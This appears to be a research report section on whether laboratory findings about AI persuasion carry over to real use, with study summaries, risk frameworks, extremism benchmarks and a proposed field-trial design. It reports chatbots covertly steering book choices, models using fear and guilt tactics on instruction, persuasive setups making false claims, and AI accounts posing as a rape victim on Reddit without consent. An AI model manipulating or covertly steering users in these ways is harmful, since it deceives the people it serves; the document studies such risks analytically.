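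For an extremist forum, the equivalent would be a user who stays away during a campaign and returns when it ends. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026), a report on a workshop about digital services, concludes that nothing can replace a well-run long-term experiment for checking a proxy. Even a few such experiments are valuable to a platform that otherwise relies on short ones.

### Calibrating a proxy

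A biased proxy can still be useful if its bias is predictable. In the Google tests, when the number of visitors to an advertiser's website rose 10%, the number of people who bought something or took another action the advertiser wanted typically rose only 5.8%. The extra visitors were less interested than the people who would have come anyway. An advertiser who knows this can adjust for it. Similarly, visitors brought to a counseling website by an ad may be less likely to ask for help than those who found the site themselves.

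Some proxies seem too weak for such a simple correction. WARC, a marketing publication, reports that a study of more than 60 digital campaigns found no relationship between click-through rates and sales. Clicks may be useless as a proxy for sales, but a single campaign's effect on sales is so hard to measure that noise could also hide a real relationship.

*Predicted Incrementality by Experimentation (PIE) for Ad Measurement* (Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer, 2023) used 2,226 randomized ad tests at Meta to check last-click attribution, a common measure that credits an ad with a purchase if it was the last ad the buyer clicked on. This measure explained only 19% of the variation in the ads' true effects per dollar. The researchers then trained a model on the randomized tests to predict the true effect from many features of a campaign, including its click-through rate, its last-click purchases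 and the share of people who saw the ad. For campaigns left out of the training, the model explained 88% of the variation.

The clicks contained useful information, but the researchers needed many experiments to interpret it. A model trained on 50 experiments explained 37% of the variation, and one trained on 400 explained 72%. The model did worse on unfamiliar kinds of campaign. When the researchers trained it without any travel companies and tested it on travel ads, the share it explained fell by 25 percentage points.

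Counter-extremism researchers can't build such a model yet, because they have run few randomized trials and those trials measured different outcomes. Even a model trained on hundreds of shoe ads would probably fail on ads for exit programs, given how badly the Meta model did on travel. Researchers who study AI persuasion could collect the necessary data sooner, because one large experiment can compare dozens of versions of a conversation. They would have to record what participants do as well as the beliefs participants report.

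## How far do laboratory findings on AI persuasion carry over to the field?

AI systems reliably change the opinions of paid volunteers who talk to them, and they can change what those volunteers sign, donate or choose. In the second petition experiment, for example, talking to an AI raised signing by 19.7 percentage points. In ordinary life, the total effect also depends on how many people have such a conversation. That could be fewer than 1% of the people a campaign targets, or as many as half of an assistant's users. Field data are scarce, and they are better evidence of whether people will talk to a persuasive chatbot than of whether it changes their minds.

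### Political conversations

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults. Participants rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, talked to one of 19 language models that argued for it, and then rated their agreement again. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. Agreement rose by 9.4 points more than in a control group that had no persuasive conversation. The researchers estimate that the best combination of model, training and instructions would have raised it by 15.9 points.

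The most effective instruction was to provide facts and evidence, which had an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for simply telling the model to be as persuasive as possible. Across all conditions, the number of checkable claims explained 44% of the variation in persuasiveness. Tailoring the argument to the person added only about 0.4 points.

Training affected persuasiveness more than model size did. Two versions of GPT-4o, probably the same size but trained differently, differed by 3.5 points in persuasive effect, while a tenfold increase in computing power predicted a gain of only 1.6. Adding a model trained to pick the most persuasive of several candidate replies raised the effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with an older version of GPT-4o. A campaign could therefore build a persuasive chatbot without access to the largest models.

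About 30% of the claims made by the most persuasive setups were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average. The falsehoods don't seem to have been what persuaded people, since telling one model to make up information did not make it more persuasive.

The later comparison with human experts, which covered 18,978 conversations, supports the idea that AI persuades by making many claims. The table shows the effects on attitudes compared with a neutral conversation.

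| Persuader | Effect (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 |
| Professional fundraisers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI systems | About 13 to 14 |

The AI systems wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI systems to roughly the debaters' length and speed, the systems' advantage over the coached debaters disappeared (a difference of 0.0 points, with an interval from −1.7 to +1.6). Many field campaigns use text messages or social media replies, where a 294-word answer would be unusual. In those formats, AI may persuade no better than a skilled person, though it would still be far cheaper.

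Newer models may also be more persuasive than older ones. In 2025, Chen and colleagues found that chatbots were about as persuasive as real campaign ads. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) repeats the comparison with newer models and finds them more persuasive than the ads. Earlier research is too sparse to show a trend. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) includes only seven studies, some of which measured how persuasive a message seemed instead of whether it changed anyone's mind.

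### Investments, health and shopping

In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in the United States, the United Kingdom and India. Participants discussed a public policy, an investment or a dietary supplement with the model, which had a hidden goal of promoting one side. In one condition, the researchers told it to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt. In another, they told it not to deceive anyone. A control group instead read a set of cards that also favored one side.

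Participants then had a chance to act on their views, for example by signing a petition or by risking part of a bonus on the investment. The results varied by subject:

- **Finance:** Both versions of the model changed more beliefs than the cards did, and made people more willing to invest their bonus.
- **Public policy:** Both versions changed more beliefs and increased petition signing, but neither had a significant effect on donations.
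- **Health:** The version told to manipulate reversed more people's preferences than the cards did. The other version was worse than the cards at strengthening a preference people already had. Neither significantly affected behavior.

The model may have performed poorly in health partly because the health cards used as the control were unusually persuasive. They took the form of reviews by other users, while the finance cards resembled analysts' opinions. Results in India also differed from those in the other two countries in 22 of 24 comparisons. Because results varied so much within one set of laboratory studies, no single discount is likely to convert laboratory effects into field effects.

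In the policy conversations, the model was about equally persuasive whether or not it was told to use manipulative tactics, even though it used them in 30.3% of its replies when told to and 8.8% when not. It is therefore unclear whether these tactics explain the model's success, and counting manipulative replies in real chat logs would be a poor way to estimate how many users had changed their minds.

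The shopping experiments came closer to an everyday decision. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose a free book from a catalog of 5,495. They secretly designated a random fifth of the books as sponsored, so someone choosing at random would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

| Condition | Chose a sponsored book |
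|---|---|
| Search engine that ranked sponsored books near the top | 22.4% |
| Chatbot that showed sponsored books first | 26.8% |
| Chatbot told to promote sponsored books | 61.2% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% |
| Chatbot told to promote them without being noticed | 40.7% |

Switching from a search engine to a chatbot made little difference unless the researchers told the chatbot to persuade. With that instruction, it praised the sponsored books and either added caveats to the others or described them flatly. Only 22% of participants in that condition noticed any bias.

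Salvi and colleagues conclude that labels don't significantly reduce persuasion, but their evidence is weaker than this conclusion suggests. The interval for the labels' effect runs from a fall in persuasion of about 12 points to a rise of 1 point. The researchers also tested the labels on new participants about two weeks after testing the unlabeled version, so participants weren't randomly assigned to see them.

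Participants did not spend their own money, but they could swap their book for $1. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no significant difference among the conditions. Salvi and colleagues take this as a sign that the chatbot created "genuine conviction". However, with about 400 people per condition, the persuasive chatbot could have lowered the share who kept their book by several percentage points without the study detecting it. Most people in every condition took the dollar, even though the books in the catalog cost $7.40 on average, so few can have felt strongly about their choice. The chatbot changed which book people picked, but there is no sign that it made them more willing to pay for one.

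### Reasons to expect smaller effects

Laboratory findings may not carry over to the field, most obviously because the researchers paid participants for their attention. In the 2025 experiments, participants could leave after two exchanges for full pay, but they averaged seven. That suggests real interest, though people who sign up for paid studies may be unusually cooperative. When Chen and colleagues compared transcripts, their paid survey participants seemed more persuadable or more engaged than people who had arrived through Meta ads.

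Laboratory studies also limit people's access to other sources. Salvi and colleagues asked participants not to look up the books online, and Akbulut and colleagues stopped them from leaving the browser window. Outside the laboratory, a shopper can read a bad review, and a voter may hear the other side's reply the same evening. Access to other sources could matter a great deal, because participants were poor at spotting falsehoods on their own. In the comparison with human experts, participants' sense that their partner had lied had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of the partner's claims that were false. If two opposing campaigns use equally persuasive chatbots on the same voters, each could have a real effect while the net change is close to zero.

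Most studies measure attitudes within minutes, and the effects shrink considerably afterward. In the 2025 experiments, 36% to 42% of the effect remained after a month. Chen and colleagues found that support for letting undocumented immigrants pay in-state college tuition rose by about 13 points immediately, but was about 5 points higher than in the control group five weeks later. In the longest follow-up, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months after their conversations. The AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4.

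Politeness toward the researchers does not easily explain the 1.9-point effect that remained (interval 0.4 to 3.3). But a campaign that reaches voters in the spring will probably have a much smaller effect by November than a same-day survey implies. This fading matters less when people act immediately, since a signature or a purchase still counts if the person later loses interest.

Chen and colleagues asked 12 academics and campaign practitioners to estimate what share of a video ad's effect in a survey would remain when the ad ran on YouTube. The median answer was 14%, with a range from 1% to 60%. These are guesses about videos, so they are weak evidence about conversations with AI.

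Research on "nudges" seems to support a discount of about that size. A nudge is a small change in the way a choice is presented, such as a clearer letter or a reminder. *RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2020) compared 26 trials published in academic journals with 126 trials run by two teams that work with US government agencies. On average, the nudges increased the desired behavior by 8.7 percentage points in the journal trials and 1.4 in the government trials. If the effect of AI persuasion shrank by the same proportion, 19.7 points would become about 3.

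But most of that gap probably comes from which trials get published, not from moving to a larger scale. The median nudge in the journals was given to only 484 people, so an estimate usually had to be large to reach statistical significance. The working paper estimates that a trial with no significant result had only about a 10% chance of being published. In the version published in 2022, DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70% of the gap to this selective publication, made worse by small samples. Most of the rest comes from differences between the nudges. For example, the academics more often met people in person, while the government teams more often sent letters and emails.

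The main AI experiments are less vulnerable to selective publication because they had hundreds or thousands of participants per condition, and many of their effects were far larger than the minimum needed for significance. The change of format is a more relevant concern. A campaign that replaces a nine-minute conversation with a short text message is using a different treatment, so the laboratory result may not apply.

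### Reasons to expect larger effects

Laboratory participants talk to an unfamiliar chatbot once, while many people use the same assistant for months. These users may come to trust it, and it may know far more about them than the few personal details that added little to persuasion in the 2025 experiments. Hackenburg and colleagues note that messages from someone the recipient already knows can be unusually effective. It is still unclear whether an assistant can benefit from that kind of relationship.

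Repeated conversations could also offset the fading. Suppose that one conversation shifts opinion by 10 points, that 40% of the shift remains a month later, and that the person has a similar conversation every month. If each conversation adds another 10 points, the total shift just after a conversation would level off at:

10 ÷ (1 − 0.4) ≈ 16.7 points

Just before the next conversation, the shift would be 6.7 points. The calculation probably overstates the gain, because people who have heard an argument five times have less left to learn from it. They might also notice that the assistant keeps returning to the same subject. On the other hand, if opinions kept losing 60% of the shift every month, almost none of it would remain after ten months, yet the long follow-up found that about 14% remained. Part of the effect may therefore last a long time and build up over many conversations.

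People also start most conversations with an assistant themselves. Someone who asks which mortgage to choose wants an answer and may be about to act on it, unlike a survey participant assigned to discuss nuclear disarmament. A real advertiser could also match products to customers, whereas Salvi and colleagues chose the sponsored books at random.

Users' trust can work against a persuader if they discover they are being steered. When Salvi and colleagues told participants about the sponsored books, the share who wanted to keep their book fell by about 5 percentage points in each condition with a persuasive chatbot, compared with a non-significant drop of 1 point in the search condition. Most people who had chosen to keep their book still wanted it. A company that secretly steered its users would risk losing some of them if they found out, but the experiment gives little reason to think that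 finding out would undo the choices they had already made.

### How many people would take part

*For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness*, an essay by Ben Tappin, argues that reach varies far more than persuasiveness. Popular content often reaches tens or hundreds of times more people than typical content, but very persuasive messages are rarely tens of times more persuasive than average ones. The AI experiments fit this pattern. The best setup in the 2025 experiments was about 1.7 times as persuasive as the average one, and the best petition strategy was about 1.5 times as effective as the worst.

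To see how much reach matters, suppose that a campaign buys ads for a chatbot that asks people to sign a petition. Of those who see the ad, 3.2% click on it, the average for search ads that RAND used, and a quarter of those who click finish the conversation. If the conversation raises signing by 19.7 points, as in the second petition experiment, the effect across everyone who saw the ad is:

19.7 × 0.032 × 0.25 ≈ 0.16 points

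That is about one extra signature for every 630 people. If a developer instead had its assistant make the same case to its existing users, and half of them took part, the effect across all users would be 19.7 × 0.5 ≈ 9.9 points. This effect is more than 60 times as large, although the conversation is equally persuasive in both cases.

| Scenario | Share who have the conversation | Effect across the whole audience |
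|---|---|---|
| The ad in the example | 0.8% | 0.16 points |
| An ad that offers $1 for a conversation | 0.9% | 0.17 points |
| One in 20 of an assistant's users | 5% | 1.0 point |
| Half of an assistant's users | 50% | 9.9 points |

The second row uses real data from Chen and colleagues, who ran ads on Meta offering $1 for talking to a chatbot about politics. Of the 8,253 people who saw the ad, 73 sent at least two messages. An earlier ad without payment cost about four times as much in advertising per conversation. If both ads cost about the same per viewer, people were about a quarter as likely to start a conversation without the dollar.

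All of these figures assume that people who opt in respond like paid participants, so they could be too high or too low. If people who already support the petition are more likely to click on the ad, the effect on signing could exceed 19.7 points, because the conversations mainly mobilized supporters. The effect on opinion would be smaller, because it came mostly from people who didn't already support the petition. The 19.7 points come from the more successful of the two petition experiments. Using the 12.8 points from the first experiment instead would change the two main results to 0.10 and 6.4.

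The least certain assumption is that half of an assistant's users would take part. Hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots every week, but few of those conversations concern any one petition. To reach half its users, the assistant would probably have to raise the subject uninvited, and it would then lose the advantage of letting people start the conversation.

### What field evidence shows

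Chen and colleagues assumed that the chatbot would work as well on people who came through Meta as on survey participants, but did not measure whether it changed their minds. On that assumption, they estimated that persuading one voter with the chatbot would cost $48 to $74, depending on how a campaign recruited people. Their estimate for video ads was $100.

This comparison favors the chatbot because the researchers assumed that video ads would keep only 1% of their survey effect in ordinary life, while the chatbot would keep all of it. They call the 1% conservative and acknowledge that they may be overstating the chatbot's effect. With the experts' median estimate of 14%, the ads would cost about $7 per persuaded voter. If the chatbot also kept only 14% of its effect, the $74 estimate for the unpaid Meta ads would rise to about $530. The recruitment figures are useful, but they don't show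 that chatbots persuade voters more cheaply.

Some researchers have randomly assigned AI-written messages to people who had not volunteered for a study, as in the trial of tailored replies on X described earlier. Researchers have also tested AI-written arguments on Reddit users without their consent. It is unclear whether anyone has published a randomized trial that measured what voters, patients or shoppers did after talking to a persuasive AI system in ordinary life.

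Although field evidence is lacking, Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports that political campaigns and covert influence operations already use AI to hold text conversations with voters and other members of the public. A campaign could measure the effect of these texts by sending them to a random half of its list, but it has little reason to publish the result, especially if the texts worked.

Influence operations are even harder to evaluate, because outsiders usually learn about them only after a company shuts them down. The company may report how many posts an operation produced and how many people saw them, but those figures measure reach rather than persuasion, because nobody knows what the readers would have believed without the posts. If the operators also used older methods, it is hard to tell how much of any effect came from AI.

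## How should a field test of AI persuasion be designed?

OpenAI, Google and the EU's code of practice for AI developers all treat manipulation as a serious risk, but none requires a field experiment. Developers test what a model writes, or what paid participants do after talking to it. A trial among an assistant's ordinary users is feasible, and its designers can learn from the mistakes made in evaluating counter-extremism campaigns. Getting consent and access to the developers' data is harder than doing the statistics.

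### What developers and regulators test now

In the first version of its Preparedness Framework, a policy on severe risks, OpenAI tracked persuasion alongside cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and model autonomy. It dropped persuasion in April 2025, and Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the decision. OpenAI said that persuasion needs solutions across society and doesn't meet the company's definition of severe harm. The blogger thezvi quotes and rejects this explanation in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*.

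OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet legal requirements in California and the EU, covers manipulation again. OpenAI sets graded risk tiers for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, but none for manipulation. It calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and argues that monitoring after release may work better than testing models beforehand. This is partly right, because an influence operation depends on accounts and audiences that no pre-release test includes. But monitoring can show only that someone used a model to write propaganda, not whether it changed anyone's mind.

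Google DeepMind (2025) added a harmful manipulation threshold to its safety framework in September 2025. According to Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025), the threshold covers models that people could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in high-stakes settings. The definition gives no minimum size for a substantial change. Google kept the category in the April 2026 version, which the commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* criticizes for relying on the company's own judgment. Google does test manipulation on people in the laboratory studies by Akbulut and colleagues.

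Anthropic acknowledged the risk in its 2024 Responsible Scaling Policy but wrote that it didn't yet understand persuasion well enough to make commitments about it. That year it ran a study in which paid participants rated their agreement with a claim before and after reading an argument. The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, has helped run the largest experiments, including the one on petitions. Hackenburg and colleagues name the petition experiment's paid setting as a limitation.

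The EU's code of practice is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. It lists harmful manipulation among four risks that developers of the most advanced models must assess. Developers can choose their methods, which can include studies with people. The Act itself bans manipulative practices only if they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. As Akbulut and colleagues point out, researchers can't ethically cause such harm in an experiment, so they have to use milder outcomes as proxies.

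### The Elevate benchmark

The Christchurch Call Foundation grew out of an agreement between governments and technology companies after a gunman livestreamed the murder of 51 Muslims in New Zealand in 2019. Its Elevate benchmark, which Jankowicz covered in November 2026, scores how chatbots respond to people who may be moving toward violent extremism. In "exploration" scenarios, a user seeks information, and the chatbot should notice the danger and withhold some or all of the answer. In "expression" scenarios, a user shares a grievance, and the chatbot should avoid making it more ideological. A chatbot fails a conversation if most of the judges decide that it failed.

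Windeler and Rice's *Can AI Chatbots Safely Navigate Conversations Involving Radicalization to Violence?* describes a benchmark that uses simulated users, though its results had not yet come out. The benchmark's developers based the opening messages on research into real extremists, and a panel that included people who work with former extremists checked them. An AI then played the user over several exchanges, because safeguards can weaken in long conversations. ISD's *Radicalisation in Closed Loops* (2026) also calls for tests of longer conversations.

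A simulated user has no beliefs to change, so a score from a simulated conversation measures the chatbot's replies, not their effect on people. A flat refusal might pass an exploration scenario but send a real person to an extremist forum for the answer. A reply that the judges consider too sympathetic might keep an angry person talking until he calms down. Nobody knows how often either happens. In Google's studies, the number of manipulative tactics a model used was also an unreliable guide to its influence.

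A benchmark can fail even to capture the replies that people get from the product they use. Researchers usually test models through a programming interface, and *LLM Spirals of Delusion* reports large differences between results from that interface and from the chat window.

These scores are still useful. A chatbot that praises a massacre has failed whether or not anyone believes it, and a developer can fix the problem before release. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models would argue for things like joining a terrorist group. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models almost always refused, while Gemini 3 Pro agreed to nearly every request. Google's own studies of that model did not cover extremism, so they could not have revealed this.

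### Designing the trial

Researchers should first write down exactly what they want to estimate: who is in the trial, what the assistant does for them, what the control group gets instead, and which outcome counts at what date. This avoids the problem in ISD's 2016 pilot, which defined "impact" very loosely. In an AI trial, the choice of control matters most. If the control group gets no message, the trial measures everything the campaign adds, including the effect of a simple reminder, so measuring what the persuasive conversation itself adds requires a control group that gets a reminder.

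A computer should then assign people to groups at the moment the assistant would deliver the message, for example when they ask about an election, so that both groups are equally interested in the subject. It should assign people rather than conversations, because an assistant with a memory could carry an argument from one conversation into the next. The developer must prevent divergent delivery by stopping its own systems from picking the most receptive users.

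The control group must go without the treatment until the last measurement. Companies like to give everyone a feature that seems to work, which would end the comparison. The 2019 redirect campaign ran in every American county and never had an untreated control group. Developers also update their models often, so any update during the trial should reach all groups on the same day, and the developer should record it in a public log.

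Researchers should analyze everyone assigned to each group, including people who ignore the assistant or delete their accounts, to avoid another comparison of viewers with non-viewers. This is much easier if the outcome comes from records outside the platform, which still cover people who quit.

The trial should measure both behavior and attitudes, since the petition experiments found that the best strategy for changing one can be the worst for changing the other. Researchers can measure behavior using public records or purchases. To measure attitudes, they can survey a random sample from each group. Ideally, a university would run the survey and ask about several subjects, so that participants are less tempted to please the developer. Researchers should repeat the survey after several months, because the effects of AI conversations fade.

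An average effect can hide how the people most at risk respond, so researchers should define an at-risk group using only information from before the trial and recruit enough of its members to report their results separately. They should also look for harm as carefully as for success, by testing for effects in both directions and by measuring people the assistant never spoke to, as Ferrali and Larreguy did with the followers of harassed activists. An independent board could check the results partway through and stop the trial under a strict rule set in advance, so that a chance result early on doesn't end it.

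The researchers should register all of this, along with the smallest effect that would matter, before they see any results. Readers can then tell an informative null result from a trial that was too small. Outsiders should do the analysis and have a contractual right to publish it. In Facebook's redirect pilot, by contrast, Moonshot evaluated a method it had helped invent.

### A worked example with voter registration

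Suppose a developer wants to know whether its assistant can get Americans to register to vote. Registering takes a few minutes, and most states let researchers check the voter file, which covers even people who stopped using the assistant. The researchers recruit 60,000 unregistered users who agree to join a study of how an assistant's suggestions affect everyday decisions. When a participant next asks about voting, moving or a government service, a computer assigns them to one of three groups.

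| Group | People | What the assistant does |
|---|---|---|
| Holdout | 20,000 | Answers the question as usual |
| Reminder | 20,000 | Answers, then adds a sentence and a link about registering |
| Conversation | 20,000 | Does the same, then offers to talk about registering and argues for it truthfully if the person accepts |

The main outcome is whether the person is on the voter file four months later. The researchers also check who votes in the next election. After a week and again after six months, they survey 2,000 people per group about whether voting matters and how much they trust the assistant. To look for harm, they count complaints and the people who turn off the assistant's suggestions. In states where voters register with a party, they compare the parties that people in each group choose. A truthful, nonpartisan conversation shouldn't favor either side, so a clear difference would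 be a reason to stop.

To choose the sample size, suppose that 10% of the holdout group and 11% of the reminder group would register. If one in ten people accept the offer to talk, and talking makes them 10 percentage points more likely to register, the conversation group would reach 12%. Registering is not a rare act, so the earlier sample-size formula needs a small correction for the people who don't register. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference between the reminder and the conversation, each group needs about:

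7.85 × [*p₁*(1 − *p₁*) + *p₂*(1 − *p₂*)] ÷ (*p₁* − *p₂*)² = 7.85 × (0.0979 + 0.1056) ÷ 0.01² ≈ 16,000 people

With 20,000 people per group, the trial would have about an 88% chance of detecting the effect. But if only 2% of people accepted the offer, it would need nearly 390,000 per group, so a small pilot should measure acceptance first.

The at-risk group here could be the heaviest users, who may trust the assistant most. If they make up a tenth of the participants, the 95% interval for their group would extend about 2 points either side of the estimate, which is too wide to be much use. Recruiting enough of them to make up half the trial would narrow that to about 0.9 points. The researchers would then have to give heavy users less weight when calculating the overall average.

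The table shows some possible results and what each would suggest about harmful uses. Unless otherwise noted, the figures compare the conversation with the reminder.

| Possible result | What it would suggest about harmful uses |
|---|---|
| +1.5 points (0.9 to 2.1), and 10% of people talked | Talking raised registration by about 15 points among those who did it, similar to the petition experiments. Someone who controlled an assistant could probably mobilize willing users for easy actions. |
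| +0.1 points (−0.5 to 0.7), and 10% talked | The conversation could still have an effect of up to 7 points on people who talk. An operator who got more users to talk might succeed. |
| +0.1 points (−0.5 to 0.7), and 60% talked | An effect above about 1.2 points on people who talk is unlikely. Laboratory results greatly overstate the danger for actions like this. |
| No difference, but both groups beat the holdout by 1.5 points | Access to users matters more than the AI's arguments. A campaign that could insert links into answers might achieve as much. |
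| −1.2 points (−1.8 to −0.6) | Open persuasion provokes reactance. Hidden persuasion might not. |
| +1.5 points in registration, but no difference in turnout | Uses that need one quick act are more worrying than uses that need lasting commitment. |

These results don't transfer directly to harmful persuasion. Encouraging people to do something most of them approve of is easier than recruiting them to a violent group, but a malicious operator could lie or exploit private information. The trial is more useful for learning how many users will talk, how much a conversation adds to the effect of sending a link, and how long the effect lasts.

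Researchers could also use the trial to calibrate laboratory studies. If the same conversation raised registration by 20 percentage points among paid volunteers and by 10 among users who chose to talk, the field effect would be half the laboratory effect. One ratio would not justify halving every laboratory result, since effects vary by subject and country. Repeating the comparison with other subjects, for example vaccination and savings, would show whether the ratio is stable.

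Researchers can get some field evidence on dangerous conversations if they **randomize the protection instead of the persuasion**. Suppose a chatbot's standard reply to a user with a violent grievance is to challenge the violence and decline to help. Researchers could also offer confidential counseling to a random half of such users. Everyone would receive at least the standard reply, and imminent threats would stay outside the trial. If 1% of users would contact a counselor anyway and the offer raised that to 3%, the trial would need only about 770 people per group to measure uptake. Measuring whether users became less extreme would take a larger trial and a longer follow-up, but even the smaller trial would provide evidence about real people that Elevate can't.

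### Consent and the Zurich experiment

The best-known field experiment on AI persuasion ended without a published result. From late 2024 to early 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people state an opinion and invite others to change it. The accounts posed as ordinary users. One claimed to be a rape victim, another a trauma counselor, and another a black man who opposed the Black Lives Matter movement. For some comments, a second AI model guessed the original poster's age, gender, ethnicity and politics from their earlier posts. The researchers didn't ask for consent, and the forum's rules prohibited undisclosed AI comments.

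Users of the forum award a "delta" to a comment that changes their view. In an unpublished draft, the researchers reported that the AI comments earned deltas three to six times as often as human ones.

After the researchers told the forum's moderators about the experiment, the moderators made it public in April 2025 and complained to the university. Reddit banned the accounts and threatened legal action. The researchers replied that they had reviewed each comment before posting it, and that the study was important enough to justify breaking the rule. The university's ethics committee had advised them beforehand to inform participants as far as possible and to follow the platform's rules, but its advice wasn't binding. The university issued a formal warning and promised stricter reviews, and the researchers decided not to publish.

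The comparison with humans would have been weak evidence anyway. The researchers randomly assigned posts to different kinds of AI comment, but they didn't randomize whether a post got an AI or a human comment. People chose which posts to answer, and the human average included careless one-line replies. The AI comments also used invented identities, and a comment from a supposed rape victim may persuade because of the false story, which a human liar could also tell. Finally, a delta is a public statement made soon after an argument by someone who had asked to be persuaded, so it doesn't show whether the change lasts or how people who hadn't asked would respond.

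A better version could have used volunteers. The moderators could have invited members to join a study in which some replies would come from an AI, with the details revealed at the end. The researchers could then have randomly assigned each volunteer a reply from either the AI or a recruited human writer. Volunteers may be more trusting or more suspicious than other members, but the result would at least have been publishable.

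The voter-registration trial can work similarly. Participants would agree in advance to a study of the assistant's suggestions, without learning which suggestion researchers are testing. They could leave at any time. The assistant doesn't need to deceive anyone. If someone asks why it brought up voting, it can say that it is encouraging people to register as part of the study. Researchers would exclude minors and anyone in a crisis. Afterward, they would tell all participants what they tested, as Akbulut and colleagues did with a video, written instructions and a compulsory quiz.

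Asking for consent will change the results somewhat. Participants who know about the study may pay more attention to the assistant's suggestions, and random assignment can't remove this effect because it occurs in every group. Researchers can at least compare how volunteers and other users used the assistant before the study, and give more weight to volunteers who resemble the people who declined.

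### Who holds the data

Outsiders can test a model's replies and pay people to talk to it, but only the developer can run this trial on its own assistant. The developer controls what the assistant does for each user and can log who received the offer, who ignored it, and what people asked in the following months. It may also know enough about users to match them to public records. An outside team that sees only the conversations people choose to share would be missing most of the data for the intent-to-treat comparison.

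Independent researchers therefore need access before the trial begins. They should generate the random assignments, so that the developer can't redraw them after seeing who is in each group. The developer should also disclose any other experiments running on the same users.

Because the conversations are private, researchers could analyze them inside a secure system that lets them take out statistics but no transcripts. A separate organization could match participants to the voter file and return only a code for each person and whether that person had registered. The developer would then never learn who had registered, and the researchers would never see names. Results for very small groups could still identify someone, so the organization would also have to set a minimum group size.

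The EU's Digital Services Act lets approved researchers request data from the largest online platforms and search engines, but it doesn't require a company to run an experiment. Whether the Act covers a particular chatbot depends on how regulators classify the service.

Meta's research on the 2020 US election is the closest precedent for such a test. Outside academics worked with Meta staff on experiments with consenting Facebook and Instagram users, registered their plans, and had the final say over what they published. But Michael Wagner, the project's independent observer, called the arrangement "independence by permission", because the academics relied on Meta's staff to tell them what data existed. Critics later pointed out that Meta had made emergency changes to its news feed during one of the experiments, which also affected the control group and so may have altered what the experiment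 was comparing. An AI developer that updates its model every few weeks could cause the same problem more often.

### Are laboratory tests enough?

Many safety decisions can't wait for a field trial. The model may be replaced before a six-month follow-up ends, and a trial among ordinary users can start only after release. Laboratory tests are faster and cheaper. Their defenders add that any error in these tests is probably to overestimate how persuasive a model is, because paid volunteers pay attention and hear only one side.

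Tests of whether a model attempts persuasion take even fewer resources. *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics* argues that on the most dangerous topics, even a low success rate could cause serious harm, and that a study's participants may not include the vulnerable people an AI would influence most. A developer doesn't need to know how many people a model could recruit to a terrorist group before training it to refuse.

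That argument is convincing for requests no model should fulfill. It works less well for persuasion that is usually legitimate, such as political campaigning, advertising and health advice. A developer can't ban all such persuasion, so it has to decide how much risk to accept, and laboratory results are a poor guide to how much risk there is. Laboratory tests can also understate the risk, since they can miss the effects of months of use and the mobilization of people who already agree.

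Overestimating the danger also causes problems. If every capable model changes opinions in the laboratory, then either all of them will exceed a threshold based on laboratory effects or the threshold will have to be set at an arbitrary number. Developers may then ignore the threshold or drop persuasion as a risk category. Field trials could give a phrase like "substantially change beliefs and behaviors" a concrete meaning, such as a specified increase in some action among all of an assistant's users.

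But field evidence can also give false reassurance. Finding that a polite voter-registration message had no detectable effect would be a bad reason to remove safeguards against terrorist recruitment. A company that wanted to delay regulation could insist on field evidence that only it can collect, then take years to collect it. Regulators can avoid this delay by imposing precautions based on laboratory results and relaxing those precautions only when a field trial is precise enough to rule out the effect they fear.

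It is most practical to require field trials when a developer adds a feature that gives an assistant more influence over its users, such as sponsored recommendations or suggestions that users didn't ask for. Developers often release features gradually anyway. If a service with 100 million users kept a random 1% on the old version for six months, the holdout group would have a million people. The developer could compare how the two groups' purchases or other choices changed, and outside researchers could survey volunteers from both about their beliefs.
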